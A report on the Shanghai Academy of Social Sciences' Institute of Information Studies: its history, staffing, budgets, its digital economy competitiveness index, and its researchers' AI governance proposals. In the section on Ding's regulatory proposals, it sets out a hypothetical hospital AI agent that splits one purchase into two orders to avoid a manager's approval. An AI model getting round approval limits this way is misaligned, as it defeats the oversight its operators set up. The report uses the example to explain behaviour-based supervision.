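# The Institute of Information Studies of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its AI governance research

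## The institute's history, leadership and research teams

The Institute of Information Studies (信息研究所) is a public research institute in Shanghai with about 50 staff. It belongs to the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS), and the city budget pays for most of its work. The institute began in 1978 as an information service for scholars. Its researchers now study the digital economy, cyberspace security, regional development and policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and they write for officials as well as other academics.

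Most of the reliable information about the institute's past comes from official filings. Shanghai's publicly funded bodies publish annual budgets and accounts, which usually open with a short description of the body's duties and internal units. These filings are good evidence for names, dates and legal status, but weaker evidence for what researchers were working on at a given time, because the descriptions are brief and the institute appears to have reused old wording from year to year.

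### The institute's place in SASS

SASS was founded in September 1958. An existing economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined it that month, according to the SASS Institute of Economics' 2026 budget (*上海市2026年市级单位预算*). The academy now consists of a head office and 15 subordinate units, according to the academy-wide budget for 2026 (*上海市2026年市级部门预算*). The units' subjects include law, history, religion, philosophy, the world economy and journalism. All 16 bodies are public institutions (事业单位), a Chinese legal category for state-backed organisations that provide services such as research, teaching or health care but are not government departments.

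SASS describes its purpose as building a "new socialist think tank" that ranks among the best in China and is known abroad. It does academic research, teaches postgraduates and advises government, and its head office has a think tank department alongside its research department and graduate school. In 2026, SASS aims to win at least 60 national, provincial or municipal research projects and publish at least 100 papers in its top category. It also wants at least 40 of its internal briefs, short policy reports that go to officials and usually stay unpublished, to draw written comments from leaders of provincial or ministerial rank.

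The institute (上海社会科学院信息研究所) has some independence within this structure. In its accounts for 2021, it described itself as a separate legal person in the category of units that the city funds in full, although it also earns research income. Its legal representative at the time was Wang Dezhong (王德忠), who was not its director. The institute awards master's degrees in information science, in cyberspace governance, and in scientific socialism and the history of the international communist movement. For doctoral students, it relies on two sister institutes, one for applied economics and one for Chinese Marxism.

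The institute appears under several English names. A profile of the institute (2016), reposted on a third-party website that December, uses "Institute of Information Sciences". Another profile (2020), reposted on the same website, uses "Institute of Information Science" and, in one place, "Institute of Information". The Chinese name has stayed the same since 1992 and is the safer search term.

### From academic information to national strategy

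The institute opened in October 1978 as the Institute of Academic Information (学术情报研究所). The word *qingbao* (情报) can mean information or intelligence, and in Chinese librarianship it covers collecting, sorting and summarising publications. In December 1992 the city's staffing commission, which controls the size and names of public bodies, approved the present name, which replaced *qingbao* with the more general word *xinxi* (信息, information).

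The institute continued its documentation work after the change of name. The profile reposted in 2016 describes its products as largely services to other people's research: a monthly digest of foreign social science, two internal newsletters, one on world socialism and one of academic news, and a website on shipping that it ran with the Shanghai Library and Shanghai Maritime University. It also worked on the Asia-Pacific pages of the United Nations Public Administration Network (UNPAN-AP), an online service on public administration. The institute's 2017 budget similarly defines it as an "information think tank" for social science information research and academic information services.

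The institute dates its change of direction to 2016, when SASS became one of 25 organisations in a national pilot scheme for high-end think tanks. According to the 2021 accounts, it then began to organise its subjects and staff around the major strategies of the Party and the state. It planned to make research on "strategic information" the core of its work, support that research with large specialist databases, and share the results through forums and think tank reports. By 2021 its formal duties had changed accordingly, and it was responsible for gathering and analysing strategic as well as academic information and for building four databases, on the Silk Road, the Yangtze River economy, global cities and foreign social science.

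The reorganisation was the academy's decision more than the institute's. The 2021 accounts attribute it to SASS's "unified" plan, and the SASS Institute of Applied Economics similarly links its own aims to the think tank pilot in its 2026 budget. But the institute's interest in digital policy is a little older than the official turning point. The 2020 profile dates the institute's first blue book on cyberspace security (a blue book is a yearly collection of research reports on one subject) to 2015, and the profile reposted in 2016 already includes a research centre for information security. The pilot scheme probably expanded this work and gave it a higher rank, rather than starting it.

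By October 2020 the institute had also added a master's programme in cyberspace governance. Its 2016 profile lists master's programmes only in information science and scientific socialism.

### Directors and deputies

There is little evidence on who has led the institute. The profile reposted in 2016 lists Wang Shiwei (王世伟), a full research fellow, as director and Dang Qimin (党齐民), an associate professor, as deputy director. Its Chinese and English versions give 47 research staff, 27 of them senior, while the Japanese version gives 38 and 18, so at least one version was out of date when the website reposted the text. All three versions give the same two names, so Wang Shiwei probably did hold the post, but the profile does not show in which years.

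The accounts for 2021 are more reliable because the institute prepared them itself as an official filing. They name Wang Zhen (王振) as director and Ding Botao (丁波涛), who also writes on AI policy, as deputy director. Wang Zhen must have taken over after the earlier profile was written and before these accounts were prepared. The date can't be narrowed using the October 2020 profile or the budgets for 2017 and 2020, since none of them names a director. His research field and any other posts at SASS are also unconfirmed.

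The institute dates its change of direction to 2016, when Wang Shiwei may still have been director, and presents it as part of the academy's plan. Wang Zhen was in charge when the new description of the institute's duties first appeared in the official filings, but the evidence does not support crediting him with the change. It is also unclear who directs the institute now, because its 2024 budget (*上海市2024年市级单位预算*) and its published targets for 2026 list no office-holders.

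The director's name is easily confused with those of two other people. Wang Zhan (王战), who also writes on AI, has a name that differs by one letter in English. Another SASS scholar, Wang Zhen (王震), shares the director's English spelling but has a different Chinese character. This Wang Zhen specializes in international security and Chinese foreign policy and was a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute in 2018 and 2019. An English-language search for the director's work can easily return the other Wang Zhen's publications, so the Chinese characters help tell the two apart.

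### Research teams and staff

Five descriptions of the institute's internal structure are available from 2017 to 2024, four in its filings, including the 2020 budget, and one in the October 2020 profile. In the unit names, "informatisation" is the usual translation of a Chinese term for the spread of digital systems through government, business and daily life. The Yangtze River Economic Belt is a national development plan for the provinces along the river, and the Belt and Road is China's programme of investment and trade links abroad.

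| Document | Research units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 budget | Six centres: information resources management, e-government, knowledge management, foreign social science information, overseas talent information, information security | General office; two editorial offices |
| 2020 budget | The same six centres and a seventh for Belt and Road information | General office; two editorial offices |
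| October 2020 profile | Six offices: world socialism, information security, science and technology innovation, city informatisation, big data, Yangtze River Economic Belt | Three academy-level centres: Belt and Road information, internet research, foreign socialism |
| 2021 accounts | Seven offices: science and technology innovation, information security, city informatisation, frontiers of foreign social science, Yangtze River Economic Belt, Belt and Road, international metropolises | An industrial innovation data laboratory; three academy-level centres: data, internet research, green digital development |
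| 2024 budget | Seven offices: science and technology innovation, information security, city informatisation, frontiers of foreign social science, Yangtze River Economic Belt, big data, international metropolises | General office; two editorial offices |

The units' names related to library science in 2017, but by 2021 most matched government priorities, such as innovation, the Yangtze region and the Belt and Road. Information security is the only team that appears in all five lists.

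The exact timing is less certain than the table suggests. The 2020 budget and the profile from October of that year seem to describe two different institutes. The institute may have reorganised completely between the two documents. More likely, it had already changed its teams and reused the old list in its budget, especially as the budget also repeats the old mission statement, with its slogan about giving information the wings of wisdom. The 2024 list could also be a reused older one.

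Smaller differences are also hard to interpret. The 2020 profile and the 2024 budget both list a big data office. The 2021 accounts instead list a data laboratory and an academy-level data centre, so the institute may have moved the work between units or only relabelled it. The academy-level centres are missing from the 2024 budget, but this doesn't show that SASS closed them, because that budget covers the institute's internal units and the centres formally belong to the academy.

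No unit in any of these lists has AI in its name, which suggests that AI was not a formal priority for the institute up to 2024. The names are a poor guide to how much its staff work on AI, however, because researchers in the offices for information security, big data, city informatisation and technological innovation could all write on AI policy, which overlaps with their fields.

No team list later than 2024 was found. The only document found for 2026 is the institute's summary of project targets, which covers the publication of its journal on foreign social science and general research funds. The institute promises to seek at least four national, provincial or municipal projects during the year but names no research topic, so the document does not show whether it planned to work on AI. Some entries appear to have been filled in carelessly. The target for the number of research reports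 is "at least 80 percent", and the measure of social influence is at least two articles.

At the time of the 2021 accounts, the institute had 50 people in permanent posts. Sixteen held senior rank: 2 full research fellows and 14 associate research fellows. The October 2020 profile lists 40 staff, including 4 full and 11 associate fellows. If both sets of figures were current when published, the institute grew by a quarter in about a year while its number of full research fellows halved, but the profile's numbers may well have been older. For comparison, the SASS Institute of Economics had 58 permanent staff in August 2025.

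The institute has fifty people in seven research offices, or about seven per office, and fewer without administrators and journal editors. Only a few researchers therefore work on each subject in the table, and a single active author can account for much of what the institute publishes on a topic.

### AI research elsewhere in SASS

Other institutes at the academy also study AI. In SASS's 2026 budget, the Institute of Applied Economics plans ten research projects, including one on the international competitiveness of the AI industry. The Institute of Economics plans 19, including one under Qi Lin (齐麟) on using explainable AI (methods that let people see why a model reached its result) to study how financial trouble spreads and to give early warning of it. These two projects concern economics more than governance, but they are the only ones in the academy-wide budget with AI in their titles.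 Several institutes, including the Institute of Information Studies, gave no project titles, so the budget cannot serve as a full list of who works on AI.

The closest overlap is with the Institute of Journalism, which dates from 1985. Its 2026 budget document, *上海市2026年市级单位预算*, lists "intelligent communication" and internet governance among the institute's research fields, and an internet governance centre among its five main research centres. The institute also runs a research base on the international governance of cyberspace for the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办), China's national internet regulator. Another unit it oversees is part of the regulator's programme for developing new think tanks.

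Because of this, it is easy to attribute the regulator's research base at SASS to the wrong institute. The 2026 budget shows that the Institute of Journalism is responsible for the base. Readers might instead assume that the host is the Institute of Information Studies, which publishes on cyberspace security, teaches cyberspace governance and had an academy-level Internet Research Centre in 2021. Similarly, an article or report on AI that carries only the SASS name could come from any of at least four institutes. If an author states an institute, that is a much better guide to the source than the academy's name.

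## Yearly reports, databases and commissioned research

The institute publishes both academic and policy work. Its accounts for 2021 give seven titles and indicate that there are others:

| Title | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 全球数字经济发展蓝皮书 | Blue book | The digital economy worldwide |
| 中国网络空间安全蓝皮书 | Blue book | Cyberspace security in China |
| 长江经济带蓝皮书 | Blue book | The Yangtze River Economic Belt |
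| 长三角地区经济蓝皮书 | Blue book | The economy of the Yangtze Delta, the region around Shanghai |
| 国外社会科学前沿 | Journal | New social science from abroad |
| 长江经济带研究要报 | Bulletin | Research on the Yangtze River Economic Belt |
| 国际互联网研究动向 | Bulletin | Trends in international internet research |

Three of the seven deal with the Yangtze region, and none of the seven has AI in its title. Several could still cover AI, especially the blue book on cyberspace security and the bulletin on internet research, but the accounts give only titles, so it is unclear how much either one does.

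The journal is the closest of these to the institute's original work as an information service. It has its own editorial office, while a second office handles UNPAN-AP, according to the institute's 2024 budget. For 2026 the institute applied for 300,000 yuan of city money to publish the journal. The targets for the year are to publish every planned issue on time, comply with the rules on content, and satisfy at least 80% of readers.

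The bulletins are harder to assess. The word *yaobao* (要报) in the Yangtze bulletin's title is a common name for digests for officials, so the bulletin may well be a series of internal briefs. The accounts do not give its readership or number of issues.

Neither the 2021 accounts nor the 2024 budget gives the size, number of users or date of last update of the institute's four databases, so it is unclear whether anyone used them.

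### How the digital economy index works

The blue book on the digital economy has received more outside attention than many think tank reports because it ranks countries. The press and academic bibliographies cite a Global Digital Economy Competitiveness Development Report (全球数字经济竞争力发展报告), which is almost certainly the same series.

The series began in 2017. According to Tang Ming (汤铭), a reporter for the Shanghai news site Kankanews, researchers at the institute compiled the first edition under Wang Zhen (王振), a vice-president of SASS. The 2021 edition, published in 2022, is by Wang Zhen, Hui Zhibin (惠志斌), Xu Limei (徐丽梅), Zhao Fuchun (赵付春) and Wang Yingbo (王滢波). It is the newest edition cited in *数字经济相关指数和指标体系研究*, a 2024 review by Zhang Yifan and Xu Xianchun of 15 Chinese and foreign sets of digital economy indicators. It's unclear whether the institute has produced later editions.

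The index scores each country on four dimensions:

- digital facilities, or infrastructure
- digital industry
- digital innovation
- digital governance

Of the index's four dimensions, the institute treats the first three as the pillars of a country's competitiveness and governance as the safeguard that keeps the system running. Zhang and Xu report that the index covers 50 countries and divides the four dimensions into 11 second-level and 22 third-level indicators. According to Tang, the first edition drew on data from more than 120 countries.

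Several of the 22 indicators are themselves indices that other organisations compile. Zhang and Xu name four:

- the World Economic Forum's Networked Readiness Index, which measures access to digital technology, its use and its effects
- the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications
- the UN's E-Government Development Index
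- a national digital competitiveness index by the Tencent Research Institute and Renmin University

Zhang and Xu criticise this reliance on other bodies, which may change or stop their indices. They also note that the World Economic Forum stopped updating its index after 2016, the year before the institute's first edition. The institute would have had to use old figures, find a substitute or drop the indicator, and Zhang and Xu don't report which it did.

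Another problem is double counting. The UN's e-government index combines three other indices, including the ITU's measure of telecommunications infrastructure, so a country with good networks could gain points under the institute's facilities dimension and again through the e-government index. The index by Tencent and Renmin University also draws on the frameworks of 20 foreign indices and indicator systems, so it could count some of the same strengths again. Even someone who knew the weights of all 22 indicators would have to break down the borrowed indices to find out how much internet access, for example, contributes to a country's total.

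None of the four indicators that Zhang and Xu name measures AI itself. By contrast, the Chinese technology company Huawei includes AI among the four technologies in its index of national connectivity. Some of the institute's other indicators may measure AI, but its ranking should not be read as a ranking of countries' AI.

### China's score and the effect of the weights

The first edition gave China a total of 62.07 and the United States 85.89. Tang also reports China's score and world rank on each dimension:

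| Dimension | China's score | China's world rank |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50.30 | 3 |
| Industry | 84.10 | 2 |
| Innovation | 58.92 | 19 |
| Governance | 54.97 | 17 |

The reported figures do not include the weights, but the four dimensions appear to be weighted equally. Equal weights give China a total of (50.30 + 84.10 + 58.92 + 54.97) ÷ 4 = 62.07, which matches the published figure. Other weights could produce the same total, but equal weights are by far the simplest explanation.

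China's total depends heavily on the weights, because its industry score is much higher than its other scores. China would have scored 66.48 if industry had counted for 40% and each other dimension for 20%, and 57.67 if industry had counted for 10% and each other dimension for 30%.

The 2018 edition shows how such a change could affect China's rank. China Banking News' *China's Digital Economy the World's 2nd Most Competitive* (2018) gives totals of 84.24 for the United States and 63.05 for China, with Singapore 2.74 points behind China. The United States scored around 85 on all four dimensions. China scored about as high on only one, presumably industry, and between 55 and 65 on the other three. Singapore almost matched the United States on innovation, so it must have been about 20 points or more ahead of China on that dimension.

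China's second place in 2018 depended on a judgement about how much industry matters compared with innovation, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Even if China and Singapore had scored the same on industry, each percentage point of weight moved from industry to innovation would have cut China's lead by at least 0.2 points, so moving about 14 percentage points would have put Singapore ahead. China scored higher on industry, so a smaller change would have done the same. If it led by 20 points there, for example, moving seven percentage points would have been enough.

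The four dimensions also don't influence the ranking equally, despite their equal weights, because the dimensions where countries' scores differ most have the largest effect. China's lowest score, 50.30 for facilities, put it third in the world, while its higher score for innovation put it only 19th. Nearly every country must therefore have scored below about 50 on facilities, while at least 18 scored above 58 on innovation.

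Neither the press coverage nor Zhang and Xu's review gives the weights of the 11 second-level and 22 third-level indicators, or the method for converting raw data into scores, so an outsider cannot reproduce the ranking from these sources. Equal weights for the four dimensions are also less certain after 2017, because they would fit the 2018 total only if China's three weaker scores averaged about 56, near the bottom of the reported range.

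### What the rankings found

The United States came first in every edition from 2017 to 2021. China was second in 2017 and 2018, third in 2019 and 2020, and second again in 2021. Singapore took second place in the 2019 edition, which covered 2018, according to China Daily's *World's top 10 most competitive digital economies*. Only two years earlier, in 2017, the institute had described the United States and China as "twin engines" whose advantage other countries would find hard to challenge in the short term.

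The institute's assessment of China's strengths was more stable. In 2017 it found that China led the United States in the consumer internet, such as mobile payments, but was behind in underlying technology. It recommended more spending on research, more training of skilled people and better institutions for digital governance. In 2018, China's rank for innovation slipped from 19th to 21st. Zhao (2021), in *China's digital economy competitiveness 3rd in world*, reported that by the 2020 edition China had overtaken the United States for first place in digital industry, but that the institute still saw room for improvement on the other three dimensions.

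That edition also ranked New York, Boston, London, Singapore and Tokyo as the top five cities, with Beijing eighth and Shanghai twelfth, both higher than a year earlier. It ranked the United States first among countries for the competitiveness of its companies, followed by Japan and China.

Both the 2019 and 2020 editions reported that the gap between China and the United States was narrowing every year. Totals are available for only the first two editions, and they show the gap falling from 23.82 points to 21.19. Most of that change came from a 1.65-point fall in the American score, while China's score rose by only 0.98. It is hard to tell whether the United States had become less competitive or the institute had changed its data, sample of countries or scoring.

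Other indices place China much lower. Zhang and Xu compare four of them, and the ranks below are for 2020 except in the case of the ITU, whose latest figures in the comparison are for 2017:

| Index | Main focus | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's index | Facilities, industry, innovation and governance | 3 | 1 |
| Huawei's Global Connectivity Index | Networks, cloud computing, connected devices and AI | 22 | 1 |
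| UN E-Government Development Index | Digital public services | 45 | 9 |
| ITU ICT Development Index | Access to communications technology and skill in using it | 80 | 16 |

These results are compatible because the indices measure different things. Zhang and Xu argue that the institute's index covers the size and quality of digital industry as well as the effects on society, so its results follow a country's overall economic development more closely than the UN and ITU indices do. Size probably explains much of China's high position. China Banking News attributes Singapore's weak industry score in 2018 to the difficulty of achieving economies of scale in a small country, while China's size makes them easier to achieve. The other indices are more useful for judging how well an average Chinese household or local government uses digital technology.

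### Research income and commissioned work

The blue books are the public part of the institute's work. Judging by its accounts, it also seems to do a good deal of research for paying clients. Its income in 2021 was 21.0 million yuan, with 15.54 million (74%) from the city's budget grant and 5.46 million (26%) from research income. It had no commercial income and received no subsidy from SASS.

Research income (事业收入) is the money that a public institution earns from its professional work, which in the institute's accounts is mainly income from research. This money came on top of the regular grant, most likely from commissions by government departments, other public bodies or companies, though it could also include competitive research grants. The accounts list no clients, contracts or subjects, so they don't show which departments used the institute or whether any of the money paid for work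 on AI.

This research income probably matters more to the institute's work than its share suggests, because most of the grant goes on pay, social insurance, pensions and other staff costs, which took up 12.3 million yuan of it in 2021. But research income is less secure than the grant. The institute's total funds for 2021, including money carried over from earlier years, were 2.38 million yuan lower than in 2020, mainly because research income fell, according to the accounts. The grant grew by about 0.59 million yuan, so research income and carried-over money together must have fallen by almost 3 million. The institute spent 1.39 million yuan more than it received that year and covered the difference from its reserves.

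For 2024, the institute budgeted for 24.04 million yuan in income, with 20.04 million from the grant and 4 million from research. That would reduce the share of research income to 17%. But the 4 million is a round budget figure, while the 2021 figure is what the institute actually received, so the comparison doesn't prove that demand for its research had fallen.

The project spending figures for 2021 and 2024 are not comparable because the institute changed how it classifies spending from research income. In 2021, it counted that spending as basic running costs, and the grant funded all 1.34 million yuan of project spending. The 2024 budget lists 4.92 million yuan of project spending, but this includes all 4 million of research income. Without that income, planned project spending was 0.92 million, less than in 2021.

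The institute's claims about its role in government are much stronger than the evidence in these filings. In its self-evaluation for 2020, it said it aimed to become a think tank that Shanghai's Party committee and government could trust, use, rely on and not do without. Under actual results, it repeated this aim almost word for word and added that the year's research was finished on time and passed its final review. It gave no example of a department that asked for its advice or a decision that used it. The form is good evidence that the institute sees advising the city's leaders as part of its job, but showing that a particular client commissioned research would require stronger evidence, such as a contract, a procurement notice or an acknowledgement from the client.

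### How the institute's performance is measured

Shanghai requires its public institutions to set targets for some of their projects and later score themselves against them. The 2020 self-evaluation covers a research fund of 670,000 yuan, cut from an original 720,000. The institute had to complete at least five projects and completed exactly five, at an average cost of 134,000 yuan. It gave itself 96.8 points out of 100:

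| Measure | Points available | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money spent | 10 | 10 |
| Number of projects completed | 17 | 17 |
| Quality: projects pass final review | 17 | 15.3 |
| Timeliness | 16 | 16 |
| Long-term management | 15 | 13.5 |
| Sharing of project information | 15 | 15 |
| Satisfaction of researchers | 10 | 10 |

The institute lost the 3.2 points because of flaws in the form, not in the research. It deducted 10% for quality because it had not clearly defined the measure, and 10% for management because the form had no measure of benefit to society. It promised to write better targets in future.

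The satisfaction measure has a more basic problem. It is listed as satisfaction among the people the project serves, but the people surveyed were researchers, and no part of the scoring covers officials who might have read the advice. The result was 80%, the minimum required.

The 2026 research targets, which cover 500,000 yuan, only partly fix these problems. They now include a measure of benefit to society, but it only counts articles. At least 90% of academy-level projects must pass an internal review, and researchers' satisfaction must again reach 80%. The 80% target for research reports is probably a mistake or a completion rate, not a promise of 80 reports. The target of four new projects appears in the general description of the year's goals, not among the scored measures. It also differs from the 2020 target, which counted completed projects.

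These forms also cover very little of what the institute does. In 2021, it set performance targets for two projects worth 978,000 yuan, less than 5% of its income, and rated both "excellent". In 2024, it again had two such projects, worth 800,000 yuan. The grant funds the scored projects, so commissioned work is not scored, although its clients might be able to judge whether the advice was useful.

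SASS as a whole uses a measure somewhat closer to influence. Its 2026 target for internal briefs counts those that receive written comments from leaders, which show that someone in power has read them. The institute's own forms have no equivalent. Even a leader's comment would not prove that a brief changed policy. Proving this would require comparing the brief with the policy before and after it and ruling out other sources of the same idea, which is difficult when the briefs are unpublished.

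## What its researchers propose on AI governance

The institute's accounts and rankings contain little about AI, but several of its researchers have published articles on AI policy under their own names. Ding Botao, the deputy director, has done so since at least 2022. These articles are good evidence of what the researchers are willing to defend in public, but much weaker evidence of what officials did with the advice or what the researchers write in internal briefs.

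### Ding's case for balance in 2022

In his February 2022 article *人工智能“上海高地”如何筑就* in the newspaper Wenhui Daily, Ding argued that whoever could reconcile innovation with risk prevention would lead the next stage of AI. He did not think Shanghai should wait until AI was completely safe. Many technologies were controversial at first because of safety problems, he wrote, but people kept adopting them and developed safeguards as they did. This argument is weaker for accidents that spread quickly or can't be undone than for harms small enough to learn from.

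Ding proposed treating products differently according to their risk. Low-risk products would get fast permits, and public bodies and state-owned companies would buy them first to set an example. Companies with riskier products would test them in particular areas and expand only once the technology had matured.

Ding also proposed insurance, because a single accident can become a public controversy and many companies were holding back. Motor insurers generally don't pay for harm caused by a defect in the car. Under his scheme, the insurer of a self-driving car would pay whether the fault lay with the driver, the manufacturer, the software developer or the online platform. A separate fund, an idea he took from the EU's approach to robotics, would top up the payments. Victims would get money without a long dispute over blame, but companies would have less reason to prevent accidents unless riskier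 products also cost more to insure. Ding did not discuss how insurers would set their prices.

The article's main proposal on governance was that government, companies, research institutions and the public should govern AI together. Ding saw the conflict between innovation and safety as a conflict between companies that want profit, a public that wants safety and a government that wants fairness. Even developers may not understand how a trained model reaches its results, and he thought this made the public more fearful. He therefore wanted the groups to discuss major uses of AI directly and find a balance they could all accept. He did not explain who would choose the public's representatives or what would happen if the groups failed to agree.

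### The July 2026 Opinions and the institute's series

On 24 July 2026, the Shanghai Party committee adopted Opinions on making the city a leading centre of AI development and governance. In Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026), Gao Qiqi, a professor at Fudan University, explains why the Opinions give development and governance equal weight. In his view, a country without strong AI models has little standing in international talks on governance, while research on governance can help companies build better models. He also thinks that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, which makes governance more urgent.

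The institute helped arrange a series of articles interpreting the Opinions, with SASS's Party propaganda department and the journal 上海宣传通讯 (roughly, Shanghai Propaganda Bulletin). The series includes at least four articles, all by the institute's researchers, in the journal's 18th issue of 2026. They cover Party leadership, safety, innovation and city government.

The article on safety, by assistant research fellow Zhao Caijing (赵蔡晶), gives the most detail about governance. According to Zhao (2026), in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地*, the Opinions include:

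- safety tests for large models and for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction
- supervision that varies by sector and level of risk, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses
- research on aligning AI with human values and on constraining its behaviour
- ethics guidelines for important fields, and ethics reviews from research through to use

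Zhao proposes these measures because large models can use tools and transfer skills between tasks, so their developers do not determine all of their behaviour in advance. Under the proposal, testing should identify the risks, and regulators should then make companies deal with them. For high-risk fields such as government services, medicine and finance, Zhao recommends an assessment before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards.

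Zhao also wants to use a Shanghai compliance centre at Model Speed Space (模速空间), a cluster of AI companies, to offer safety testing, compliance advice and ethics reviews as a single service. The centre already coaches companies on matters from data security to registering their algorithms, according to Kankanews in *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026). Combining the services would be convenient for companies, but it could create a conflict of interest, because the same organisation could end up helping a company prepare its application and then judging the result.

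Zhang Meixing (2026), in an article on city government, *人工智能赋能超大城市治理现代化*, describes an AI system in Yangpu district that helps analyse arbitration cases and draft documents. In Xuhui district, more than 20,000 households of older people have devices such as sleep monitors, smoke alarms and emergency call buttons. Zhang, an assistant research fellow, argues that such systems should be judged by whether they solve people's urgent problems, but does not discuss errors, privacy or how someone could challenge a decision. At least some of these uses seem to fall within the high-risk fields that Zhao wants to assess in advance.

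Gu Jie, an associate research fellow, focuses more on industry in *以创新链协同提升上海人工智能自主创新能级* (2026), which was first published in September and reposted by SASS in October. Gu argues that Shanghai should connect basic research, computing power, data and companies more closely, and test models in real factories and city services. Problems that appear in use would generate new data and research questions, which would lead to better models. Gu mentions safety only when quoting an official list of aims. But the same feedback would be useful to regulators, who need to know how a system behaves once people rely on it.

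In his contribution to the series, *坚持党的领导 统筹推进人工智能高质量发展和精细化治理* (2026), Ding argues that AI affects too many fields for any single department to govern, so the Party has to coordinate the work. He points to a city-level leading group on the AI industry as a way to overcome divisions between departments. He still mentions governance by many actors, but now relies on Party leadership to unite them, whereas his 2022 article emphasised dialogue between groups with different interests. The change may reflect the journal and the assignment as much as a change in his views.

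The series shows that the city's propaganda system trusted the institute to explain an important policy, but not that the institute helped write it, because the articles appeared two months after the Party committee adopted the policy. The city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, had already called for tiered supervision and better testing standards at a study session on 25 August, as Yicai (2026) reported in *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！*, so an author who recommended either measure in September was supporting the city's position.

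### Why Ding thinks cities compete through ecosystems

Ding published a longer article outside the series, *以生态制胜*, in the newspaper Jiefang Daily in October 2026 (Ding, 2026). It begins with the idea that technological revolutions have two stages. Technical breakthroughs and the building of infrastructure come first, and then the technology spreads and changes whole industries. Ding places AI at the turning point between the two.

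His evidence includes changes in both technology and business. Developers now compete to make models more efficient as well as larger, and AI agents are moving from following instructions to making their own plans. Customers are beginning to pay by the token, the small unit of text that models process, and to judge services by value for money.

If this is right, a city needs researchers, companies, customers and suitable rules that reinforce one another, and can't rely on one excellent model or laboratory. Ding thinks Shanghai is well placed because it has all of these, along with a large manufacturing base and strong international links. He reports that its 394 larger AI companies reached a combined size of 637 billion yuan in 2025, up 39.5% in a year, and that the city has almost 300,000 AI workers, about a third of the national total.

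These figures show that Shanghai has a large and growing AI industry, but they don't show that the city's ecosystem caused the growth. A national boom or a few successful companies could produce similar numbers. Ding compares the industry's growth with that of Shanghai's economy, but comparing it with the growth of AI companies in other Chinese cities would be a better test.

One of his international figures has a similar problem. Ding writes that by May 2026, Chinese models were handling 2.11 times as many tokens a week as American ones on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. The figure covers one platform and measures volume, but Ding himself says the industry is starting to care more about value. A cheap model could process many tokens while earning little.

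The ecosystem argument was also not unique to Ding or the institute. Xu Limei and Li Xianli (2026) had made it in the same newspaper in August, in *坚持创新与治理并重 加快建设全球人工智能创新高地*, and had compared American and Chinese strengths in very similar words. Xu works at the SASS Institute of Applied Economics, and is probably the Xu Limei who co-wrote the Institute of Information Studies' 2021 digital economy report. The similarity suggests that both articles drew on ideas already common at SASS or in official discussion.

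SASS is also listed first among the 15 organisations that launched the *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). The preface credits SASS experts without naming their institute, so the report cannot be attributed to the Institute of Information Studies.

### Ding's three proposals for regulation

Ding treats suitable rules as one part of the ecosystem, and he thinks Shanghai needs to improve its rules in three ways.

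The first is risk-tiered regulation, which applies stricter rules to uses of AI that could do more harm. Ding wants the city to adjust the system as technology changes. He argues that as agents make more decisions for themselves, regulators should focus less on the product and more on its behaviour and the process by which it acts.

He also wants regulatory sandboxes in places such as Lingang, a newer part of Shanghai's free-trade zone. In a regulatory sandbox, officials let companies try out new technology under supervision and with relaxed or adapted rules. This differs from the "sandbox testing" that Zhao mentions, which usually means running a model in an isolated computer environment to find its flaws. A company could do that without any change to the law.

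Ding's last proposal is to strengthen ethics reviews and have companies build ethical requirements into the whole product design process. A review during design can influence what a company decides to build, whereas one just before launch may come too late for anything but small changes. He also says the public should learn more about AI. In 2022 he had wanted the public to take part in governing it.

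Elsewhere in the article, Ding lists safety and alignment, meaning work to make AI systems act as people intend, among the fields that should receive stable, long-term research funding. The others are the mathematical foundations of AI, cognitive computing and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. He does not give a budget or say how the money should be divided, nor does he say that a company should have to solve particular alignment problems before it releases a model.

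To illustrate the proposal to regulate behaviour, suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies, and a manager has to approve any order above 50,000 yuan. Before launch, the developer registers the agent with a regulator, which learns who made it, what it is for, which model it uses and how it performed in tests. The regulator could then catch an unsuitable model, a missing safety test or a developer who can't explain where the data came from.

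Suppose the agent needs supplies costing 80,000 yuan and places two orders of 40,000 yuan each. Splitting the purchase keeps each order within the limit and avoids the manager's approval. The product has not changed since registration, so a regulator or the hospital would notice only by looking at the agent's actions over time. Supervising behaviour could mean recording orders, checking for such patterns, and making sure someone can stop the agent. Supervising the process could mean asking why the hospital let the agent place orders without a person checking them.

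This would require the hospital to store and protect detailed records, and somebody would need to check them. Registration would still be useful, because a regulator can't easily supervise an agent without knowing who is responsible for it.

### How much is new and what Ding leaves open

Most of Ding's proposals have close precedents in his own earlier work or in the city's policies. Kankanews reports that Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation already provided for a list of high-risk products and services, and for advance disclosure and subsequent controls for the rest. The table compares these precedents, using Zhao's account of the Opinions.

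| Subject | Ding in February 2022 | City policy | Ding in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Fast permits for low-risk products; limited trials for others | Lists of high-risk products (2022); tiered supervision (2026) | Tiers based on use, adjusted over time |
| Trials | Tests in particular areas | Sandbox testing of models (2026) | Regulatory sandboxes in Lingang and elsewhere |
| Ethics | No specific proposal | Reviews from research to use (2026) | Reviews, and ethics built into product design |
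| AI agents | No specific proposal | Safety tests for agents; research on constraining behaviour (2026) | Less focus on products, more on behaviour and process |
| Compensation | Insurance and a risk fund | Not covered in Zhao's account | No specific proposal |

Sandboxes were not new in October either, as Gao had proposed them for selected districts in August. Ding's clearest addition is the argument that more autonomous agents require a change in what is regulated, though this also builds on the city's plans to test agents and constrain their behaviour.

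Ding wants to set tiers by the risk of each use, but two agents with the same use can carry very different risks. A hospital agent that only suggests orders is safer than one that can spend money, so a good system would probably have to consider an agent's permissions as well as its purpose. Ding does not say whether the tiers should take permissions into account, or who would assign an agent to a tier.

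It is also unclear who would inspect agents' behaviour. Health officials understand hospitals, technology regulators understand software, and independent testers might have more technical skill than either. All of them would need access to records that companies may consider confidential. Unless the law requires companies to keep and share those records, an inspector might have little to examine after an accident.

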